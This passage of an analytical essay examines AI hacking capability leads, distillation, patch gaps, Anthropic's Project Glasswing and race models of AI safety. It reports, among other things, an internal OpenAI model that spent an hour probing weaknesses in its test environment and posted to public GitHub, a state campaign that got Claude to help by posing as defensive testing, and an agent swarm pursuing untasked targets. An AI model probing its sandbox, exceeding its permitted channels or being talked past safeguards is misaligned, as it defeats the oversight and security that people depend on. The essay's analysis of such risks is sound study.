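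CyberGym is a poor test of the disputed skill, though, because the model gets a description of the flaw and only has to make the program crash. Epoch also suspects the benchmark is essentially saturated, because some descriptions are too vague and the instructions do not make clear that a crash from a different flaw will not count. The evidence better supports Epoch's reading for exploits, but the newsletter may well be right about the easier task of causing a crash.

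### Copying a model

A follower can also avoid much of the work through distillation, which involves sending a stronger model many questions, recording the answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. For hacking tasks, it can run the answers and keep only those that work. According to Just Security, Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, in part by distillation. Rosen and Covino's estimate of China's lag does not show how much time distillation saves, because the same companies also do their own research.

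Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers. Anthropic had given only about forty organisations access to Mythos Preview by early May, so a rival had far fewer chances to copy it than to copy a model on general sale. Restricting access slows distillation while the restriction lasts, but it doesn't stop a rival from building a similar model itself.

The restriction on Mythos failed on the first day for at least a few people. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg report of April 21, describes a small group that trades information about unreleased models in a private Discord channel. Its members apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, according to Fortune (2026).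 The group reportedly carried out no attacks, but it used the model regularly and still had access when Bloomberg published. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

These people could use the model, but neither report says that they copied its weights. Anthropic could still cut off their access, whereas a thief with the weights would keep the capability permanently. Stealing the weights could close a gap of many months in the time it takes to transfer a file, but it would not give the thief the next model or the ability to train one. Training methods can leak too. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers now publish very little about them, so improvements spread mainly when employees change companies.

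Publishing a model's weights has much the same effect as theft, except that everyone gets them on the same day. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, so even the slowest followers catch up in that time if they can afford the hardware. If a company distilled or stole a model and then published the resulting weights, all of these followers would get them too.

### Falling cost and a fixed level of danger

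The cost of reaching a given level of capability would fall even if nobody copied anything. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. They also report that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which implies a halving about every seven months.

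Two trends lower the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled every two years, while better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after about three and a half years. These figures are old, though, and none of them is about hacking.

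Pilz and colleagues model performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on computing for training and the function f improves over time. As f improves, a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper, so more actors can reach it (their "access effect"). A fixed budget also buys better performance, so the leader moves ahead too (their "performance effect").

An example with invented numbers shows how a lead opens and closes. Suppose a dangerous capability, X, costs $512 million to train today, and the cost halves every six months. A leader spends $128 million on each model, a second company $16 million and a small group $1 million. The table shows each budget as a multiple of the cost of X at the time, so an actor can afford to train X once its multiple reaches 1.

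| Month | Cost of X | Leader | Second company | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $512 million | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/512 |
| 12 | $128 million | 1 | 1/8 | 1/128 |
| 30 | $16 million | 8 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 54 | $1 million | 128 | 16 | 1 |

The leader always has eight times the second company's budget, so it stays ahead. The second company still reaches X 18 months after the leader, and the small group reaches it two years after that. If the leader doubled its spending, it would reach X six months sooner, but the others would get there on the same dates as before. A hospital with an unpatched server is in danger once an attacker can break into it, even if some laboratory has a much better model by then.

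In this model, an actor's lag equals the halving time multiplied by log₂ of the ratio of the leader's budget to its own. With a halving time of six and a half months, a company that spends half as much as the leader is six and a half months behind, which is close to the measured lag of open-weight models. If the developers of open-weight models spend far less than half, distillation and other shortcuts must account for some of their speed.

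Pilz and colleagues also discuss factors that their simple version leaves out. Leading companies have widened the gap by raising their spending much faster than others, and they slow their followers down by keeping their methods secret. A ceiling on performance narrows the gap. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leader almost nothing to gain while everyone else caught up.

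### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

The gap may also have been smaller from the start than it looked. Within two days of the Mythos announcement, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could already do much of what Anthropic had advertised. He works for AISLE, which has its own system for finding flaws, so he had a commercial interest in this claim, as Anthropic did in the opposite one.

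His main test used a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, in which a function copied data from a network message into a space in memory too small to hold it. AISLE extracted that function, explained where the data came from and asked eight models to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Only one model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, and another classified the code as secure.

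The models did not have to find the function themselves, and Fort acknowledges that his tests do not show they could discover and exploit the flaw on their own. After a reader's objection, AISLE also gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. A model with that error rate would raise about 4,700 false alarms across 7,000 sound functions. The repaired function closely resembles the broken one, so the rate on ordinary code should be lower, but even 1 per cent would mean 70 false alarms to check. Finding a flaw is therefore harder than confirming one already pointed out. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* gives too little weight to that difference.

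AISLE tried to answer the objection in *System Over Model*, which reports that small models also found the FreeBSD flaw while scanning code without being told where to look. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside tester, clearbluejar, ran AISLE's tool with two open-weight models on about fifty files, a much narrower search than a whole operating system. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, though a re-run cast doubt on that result.

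Evidence from ordinary use gives the sceptics some support. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners before they got access to Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at this. The surge in discoveries after April may be due in large part to the money Anthropic and its partners spent on the search.

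By April, small models may have matched much of what Mythos could do in reading suspicious code, but in July even Kimi K3, a far larger open-weight model, could not complete a single exploit in ExploitBench. The full FreeBSD exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 304 at a time, so Mythos split the exploit across 15 requests. When AISLE described this obstacle to the small models, none of them proposed that solution, though some suggested other ways around it, which AISLE did not test. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's greatest concern had been Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. That ability also helps with finding flaws, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real without a person having to check.

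## How a lead in cybersecurity changes attack and defence

A software flaw is dangerous from the day an attacker can use it until the day the machine's owner installs a fix. If one developer's model can find flaws before other models can, defenders have a chance to install fixes before attackers can use those flaws. Whether they manage it depends mostly on the work that follows the discovery, and people still do much of that work.

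### From discovery to installation

Finding software flaws has become cheap. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total. The runs found the 27-year-old flaw, which lets an outsider crash affected machines, and several dozen lesser problems. An attacker with the same model could run the same search for the same money, and could turn the results into attacks more easily than with an earlier model. In a test on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, Claude Opus 4.6 built working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built them 181 times.

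A defender who finds a flaw in someone else's software has to check that it is real, judge how serious it is and report it to the software's maintainers, while an attacker does not have to report it to anyone. The maintainers of open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse, are often volunteers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its defence programme, these maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked the company to send its findings more slowly.

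According to the same update, a serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Companies repairing their own code can move faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic scanning tool, used the less capable Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Once a patch is out, machine owners have to test and install it. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026), an essay in War on the Rocks, gives some reasons why patching is slow. A flaw in an email program may come from a component that dozens of other programs share, so several groups of maintainers have to coordinate the fix. Nobody can simply push an update to an implanted pacemaker or halt a nuclear reactor for every patch. A better model can write and test a patch sooner, but a hospital still has to decide when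 it can take a machine out of service.

### What Mythos Preview found, and who checked

In April, Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws but could describe very few, because nearly all were still unpatched. For some of the others, it published hashes, short digital fingerprints of its private reports. Once a report is published, anyone can check it against its hash to confirm that Anthropic had written it by April, but the hash doesn't show how serious the flaw is.

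In early checks of how serious the flaws were, security contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. Results from a larger sample in May were less favourable. By then Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws. The table follows those it rated high or critical, the two most serious grades.

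| Open-source flaws, May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real, but more than a third did not deserve the model's severity rating. (The 530 reported flaws include some that maintainers agreed to receive unchecked.) Maintainers have been stricter still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ratings that Claude and maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Maintainers know better than a model how people use their software, though they may also prefer to play down its faults. The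 claim of "thousands" holds even if the maintainers are right, since half of 6,202 is about 3,100.

Some partners reported excellent results. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Both companies were judging their own code, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

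Mythos had found only one minor flaw in curl. The results were similar with OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends findings straight to maintainers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Possible explanations are that the curl code is unusually well checked and that nobody at Anthropic had filtered these reports first.

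### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to use its lead time for defence, and offered $100 million in credits for using the model. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Paganini, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. Choosing such companies made sense because a repair by Apple or Google protects everyone who installs the next update. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in healthcare and energy (Help Net Security, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, 2026).

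In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a wider, three-tier programme that loosens Claude's safeguards for security professionals it has vetted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage attack problems, five times each. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the lowest tier, they stopped 46 and the other four succeeded. In the middle tier, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. Most of the blocks in the lowest tier were deliberate, because that tier is for investigating incidents and analysing malicious software. But a company that wants to stage a realistic attack on its own network needs the middle tier, and approval can take weeks.

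Anthropic's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that this figure covers only some partners, and that Anthropic expects the full number to be at least five times higher. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the survey covered 33 organisations and that over 9,300 patches were released. Including Anthropic's own findings, the total was about 135,000 flaws, or roughly one patch for every 14 or 15 flaws. The share repaired may be higher, because one patch can fix several flaws.

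Open-source software has done much worse. On November 2, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous two months it had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, calls this "a staggering failure". The ledger surely undercounts fixes. In September it listed only 202, while Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, and VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work. But even 442 is little more than 1 per cent of the findings, and most of the rest had not yet reached a maintainer when Garrity checked in September.

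Anthropic's $100 million in credits paid for more searching for vulnerabilities, but there were too few people to check and fix what the searches found. Anthropic acknowledged this in May and has since funded or partnered with groups that help software maintainers. Krishnan wanted it to reserve some of the credits for water utilities and hospitals. That would give them access to the model, but he also says most of them lack the staff to act quickly on what it would find.

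From January 2027, Anthropic will also put more pressure on software maintainers by publishing serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It argues that flaws no longer stay secret for months, because other models increasingly find them too. It will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. If a maintainer misses the deadline, attackers could read about a flaw that has no fix. Some serious flaws had already gone past the old 90-day limit.

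### How much lead time is enough

An example with invented numbers shows what a lead can buy. Suppose the leader finds a flaw and reports it the same day. The maker needs F days to fix it, the owners need another I days to install the patch, and attackers will be able to find the flaw themselves after L days. The last machines are then exposed for

F + I − L days,

or not at all if the result is zero or less. If fixing takes 45 days and installation 60, every machine is safe by day 105. A lead of 120 days leaves 15 days to spare, and a lead of 30 leaves some machines exposed for 75. Delays before the report use up the lead as well. If the flaw waits 60 days for somebody to check it, a lead of 120 days is 45 days too short.

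The formula doesn't account for attackers using a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the time between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap". They argue that flaws can be more dangerous during this gap than zero-days, because attackers no longer have to discover them. If attackers need R days to learn enough from the patch, exposure begins on day L or day F + R, whichever comes first. The table uses the same 45 and 60 days and sets R at 5.

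| Lead | If the patch reveals nothing | If attackers learn the flaw from the patch in 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 15 days to spare | exposed for 55 days |
| 60 days | exposed for 45 days | exposed for 55 days |
| 30 days | exposed for 75 days | exposed for 75 days |

Once the patch reveals the flaw to attackers, a lead of 120 days, or even a year, is no better than one of 60 days. But cutting installation time from 60 days to 20 would reduce the exposure from 55 days to 15. These figures are for the last machine to be updated. If owners install the patch at a steady rate over the 60 days, the average machine is exposed for about 25 days with the 120-day lead and 45 days with the 30-day lead.

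A lead can still help during the patch gap by making R longer, since attackers with weaker models need more time to build an exploit. The relevant lead is over models that attackers can use. GPT-5.5 followed the Mythos announcement by only 16 days, but it had safeguards. Kimi K3 would attempt attacks, but 107 days after the announcement it still could not complete an exploit in ExploitBench. By that measure, defenders had about the 105 days in the example, but most of the open-source flaws on Anthropic's ledger needed far longer.

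### Who gains from better models

Krishnan thinks attackers gain, because they need only one usable flaw while defenders have to fix them all. This is true of breaking in, but an intruder then has to take many more steps without setting off an alarm. The British NCSC said in March 2026 that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security, rejects general claims about whether cyberspace favours attack or defence in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). She defines the balance for a particular pair of adversaries, comparing the value of each side's operation minus its cost. The costs depend mainly on how well an organisation can build and manage complicated technology. In her view, attackers often succeed because defenders manage their systems badly and because the attackers' goals are simpler. An attack can be very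 expensive when its goal is a precise physical effect. She estimates that Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran.

On Slayton's account, the same model can help defenders in one case and attackers in another. Mozilla controls its own code and can send updates directly to users, so a model that makes flaws easier to find helps it a great deal. A hospital with old equipment from twenty suppliers still finds it just as hard to organise updates, while its attackers need less skill than before.

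In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Murphy and Stone discuss "trailing-edge" organisations like that hospital, which depend on old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. Neglecting security may have been rational for them when attackers had better targets. Suppose an attack on a small clinic costs $5,000 in skilled labour and has a 2 per cent chance of producing a $100,000 ransom. The expected return is $2,000, so the attack is not worthwhile. If a model cuts the cost to $100, the attack becomes worthwhile, although the clinic's defences are no worse than before. Murphy and Stone add that attackers will have exploits ready sooner, so trailing organisations will need to become faster than today's best defenders.

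Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage eventually. Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard way of securing open-source software. The comparison works best for new code, which developers can check before releasing it. It is much less reassuring for a clinic that will be running its present software for years.

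### Evidence from real networks

The best-documented case of AI hacking is the 2025 spying campaign that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state and named GTG-1002. The operators got Claude to help by presenting the attacks as defensive testing, and they broke into only a few of their targets. Woodward and Rogoyski report that outside analysts found the tools unsophisticated and mostly open source, and thought the novelty was in how the operators coordinated them and in the volume of work. The AI hacking campaigns seen so far have relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet.

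The GTG-1002 campaign is good evidence that state hackers will give real operations to an AI, but it provides little evidence of what a lead like Mythos's would add. The hackers used a commercial coding tool months before Mythos existed, and attackers who can use a default password have little need for a zero-day. Most of what the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could detect it because the hackers were using its service. No developer would have been monitoring them if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

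At a US Senate hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He cited General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and US Cyber Command. An unnamed official gave a more modest account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). According to the official, Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together under Glasswing. It had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

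Warner's "broke into almost all" is a much stronger claim than the official's "identified certain vulnerabilities". Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, the official was anonymous, and the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Nobody has said publicly how much access the model had at the start, which matters because classified networks are normally separate from the internet. The official's version is safer to rely on, and it is still serious because these networks are among those the government protects most carefully.

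### The atomic bomb and deterrence

Krishnan compares Mythos with the atomic bomb because of its potential for coercion. Nuclear weapons let a state force concessions from an enemy it had not defeated in battle. He argues that almost anyone could soon have similar power, because other developers, foreign programmes and open-source models will soon match Mythos. The United States tries to manage cyber conflict through "persistent engagement", in which its hackers penetrate rival states' networks to counter their intrusions. Krishnan says this assumes the dangerous attackers are states. A criminal gang may have no network worth penetrating. He wants one senior official with authority over all the agencies involved, and a pilot scheme in which critical companies share information on vulnerabilities in real time.

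Krishnan also sets out the main objections from earlier scholarship: attackers' advantage comes from poor management by defenders, hacking rarely decides political disputes, and the difficulty of knowing who is behind an attack limits attackers as well as defenders. He says these points held only before Mythos. His evidence about slow patching may answer the first objection, though slow patching is largely a management problem. It does not answer the second, because finding more flaws does not by itself make a government give in. A target that learns which flaw an attacker is using can also often repair it, whereas no repair makes a city safe from a nuclear weapon.

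More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also disputed that Mythos was so exceptional, calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wrote this in a letter asking the administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down the models' abilities. If they are right, the April announcement changed less than Krishnan believes, but the skill has also spread further than he feared.

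There is little sign so far that the flaws themselves have caused the chaos he predicted. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic. This is mildly reassuring, but the catalogue leaves out thousands of findings that are still private, and attackers may have used some flaws without anyone noticing.

Deterrence could become harder. A government that wants to punish an attack has to know who made it, and great technical skill used to be a sign that a state was responsible. That sign is less reliable when criminals can rent or download AI with similar skill.

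### Hidden stocks of zero-days

Intelligence services keep some zero-days secret to use for spying or sabotage. Each one is useful until somebody else finds the flaw and the maker fixes it. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study of more than 200 zero-day exploits, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a stock in a year. At that rate, a service with 100 secret flaws would still have about 75 after five years. If better models raised the rate to 40 per cent, the service would have about eight left after the same period.

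The 40 per cent figure is invented, but there are signs that rediscovery is becoming more common. Anthropic gave this as the reason for shortening its deadlines. Duplicates on its ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, though some of that jump probably reflects late bookkeeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches. Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

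A state with early access to a leading model can also replace what it loses. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reports that the speed and efficiency of Mythos impressed the NSA. Officials did not say what flaws the model had found in Microsoft's products or whether the agency already knew about them. It is also unclear whether any part of the government has used the model to attack anyone.

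If the NSA finds a new flaw in Windows, it can protect American networks by telling Microsoft, or it can keep the flaw for its own use. Keeping it becomes less attractive as China becomes more likely to find it too. Theft is another risk of keeping it. In 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools, which others used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Krishnan puts the damage at ten billion dollars.

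Secret flaws have never suited deterrence well, because a state that reveals one to threaten an enemy also shows the enemy what to repair. If flaws are now repaired sooner, they are even less useful for threats that must last for years, and an intelligence service that expects to lose one soon has more reason to use it early. Glasswing speeds up repairs for every country at once. When Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw that Mythos found, it may be destroying an American or Chinese spying tool, and neither government can object without admitting it knew about the flaw.

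## How a lead changes the choices of a developer and its competitors

A developer with the strongest model has to decide who may use it. It can sell the model to everyone with few restrictions, sell it with safeguards, give it only to selected organisations, or keep it for its own staff. The table lists the usual effects of each choice.

| Choice | Revenue | Security | Reputation | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
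| General release | Largest at first | Attackers get the model too | Credit for the best product, blame for any misuse | They can test and distil it, and customers press them to match it |
| Release with safeguards | Somewhat smaller, because some customers meet refusals | Only as good as the safeguards | Complaints about refusals, but less blame | They can distil whatever the safeguards allow |
| Restricted access | Small | Few users, though access can leak | Careful to some, self-serving to others | They know what is possible but have little to copy |
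| Internal use only | None directly | No customer can misuse it, but theft and the model's own mistakes remain | Little effect until staff or incidents reveal it | They have to guess how far behind they are |

Developers also mix these options. In June, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5 but put Fable 5 on general sale with stronger safeguards, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another mix under discussion, in which the public would get the strongest models only through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications.

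Keeping a model internal costs a developer less than it might seem to, because the developer can still use it to build the next one. But it doesn't remove the risks. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) recounts an incident that OpenAI reported in July. An internal model had been told to share its results on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Instead, it spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment, then posted a request for changes on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

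Suppose a hypothetical developer is four months ahead of its closest rival, and its new model would earn $500 million a month until the rival has a similar one and $200 million a month afterwards. Holding the model back for three months costs the developer $1.5 billion, and no outsider can use the capability during that time. Waiting another three months costs $900 million more, but in the last two of those months customers and attackers can get a similar model from the rival. The business magazine Inc. Russia notes that a developer that delays can also lose customers and its technical advantage, especially if competitors keep releasing stronger models.

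The usual argument is that a lead gives a developer time for safety, because waiting does the most good while the lead lasts and a developer that expects to stay ahead has room to be careful.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known mathematical version of the argument. It models n teams racing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

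A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Since a team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions, skill usually decides the race when μ is large, but recklessness often decides it when μ is small.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which means that the leader can safely choose

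s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises the safety level to 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve their race model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2.

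| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk in every case where there is any risk. More teams generally raise it too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. For example, with μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

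Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know about capabilities, whether their own or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and so does a team that knows its rival is close behind. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, though full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if every team knows all capabilities and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. *Racing to the Precipice* is not based on data, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a result, stated in its title, that fits the idea that weak teams gamble.

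### How long a lead to expect

If a lead makes caution affordable, it matters how long leads usually are. Suppose n developers stand at random points in a range of 12 months. They cut the range into n + 1 pieces, counting the two ends, and each piece has the same expected length. The expected gap between the top two is therefore

12/(n + 1) months,

which is four months with two developers and two months with five.

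Leads vary widely around the average. The chance that the leader among n developers is more than g months ahead is (1 − g/12)^n. A leader that needs more than six months for its safety work has a 25 per cent chance of having that long with one rival and about a 3 per cent chance with four. The formula is a rough guide to what happens when more companies join a race without changing its overall spread, because real developers aren't spaced at random. They hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, which keeps them closer together, while a company that spends far more than the rest may pull ahead.

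### What the race model leaves out

A small lead is worth less to actual developers than it is in the race model, which has one finish line and one winner. Developers release new AI models every few months, and the company in second place still has customers. This holds at least until somebody builds a system so powerful that the others can't catch up.

*Racing to the Precipice* also treats building an AI and letting people use it as a single step, so a winner can't restrict access to a risky model while it works on safeguards. The paper leaves governments out of its analysis too.

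*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. A cyberattack using a leaked model would hurt some hospitals badly and a rival developer hardly at all. The developer responsible might face lawsuits and lose customers, or escape most of the cost, and how careful it was would depend on which outcome it expected.

Unsafe companies can also get caught. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a repeated race in which two teams split the market each round in proportion to their speed, and a team that skips safety may be exposed and earn nothing. If skipping safety doubles a team's speed, the team gets two-thirds of the market against a careful rival instead of half. Counting only these earnings, it still does worse than if it had been careful when the chance of exposure is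 above one in four, because three-quarters of two-thirds is one-half. Outside testers can therefore make caution more profitable by exposing teams that skip safety.

A newer race model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), complicates the 2013 finding about knowledge. In this model, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slow pace. One likely reason is that a firm won't hold back for long if it can't see whether its rival is doing the same. The 2013 result applies to a single choice, so the newer one seems the better guide for developers that meet in the market every few months.

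Racing may not be in a developer's interest at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a leader gains from slowing down because it takes fewer risks itself and gives its rivals less reason to take them.

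### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's company policy connects leads with caution. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections, which implied that it would pause if the protections weren't ready. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, the day its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview.

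In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now promises to delay in only two situations:

- Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
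- Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that strong argument. Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic has not promised to delay if it has no clear lead and even one such competitor is careless. This resembles the leader's rule in the race model, where the leader's level of safety falls as its lead, Δ, shrinks. Two evenly matched developers with this policy could each continue development because of the other.

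The policy does not specify how many months make a lead significant, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether it has such a lead. For example, it seems to have overestimated its lead with Mythos Preview.

A lead in hacking wouldn't have triggered Anthropic's promise to delay, because "highly capable" for now means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the new version of the policy no longer mentions cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as a capability under assessment. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos in April therefore went beyond its promise. That month, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

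Williams and Freund, in an analysis published with the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the change because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably because the old policy already had an escape clause for when competitors were less careful, and they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the old policy easily gave the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for that. The policy's wording supports his defence, but people outside the company had relied on the impression.

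### An extra year or two

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of AI agents could do when it pursued targets that nobody had given it. He thought a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

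He argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. The leads measured in 2026 are all much shorter. A developer with a four-month lead can't spend an extra year on safety work without falling behind, unless its competitors slow down too.

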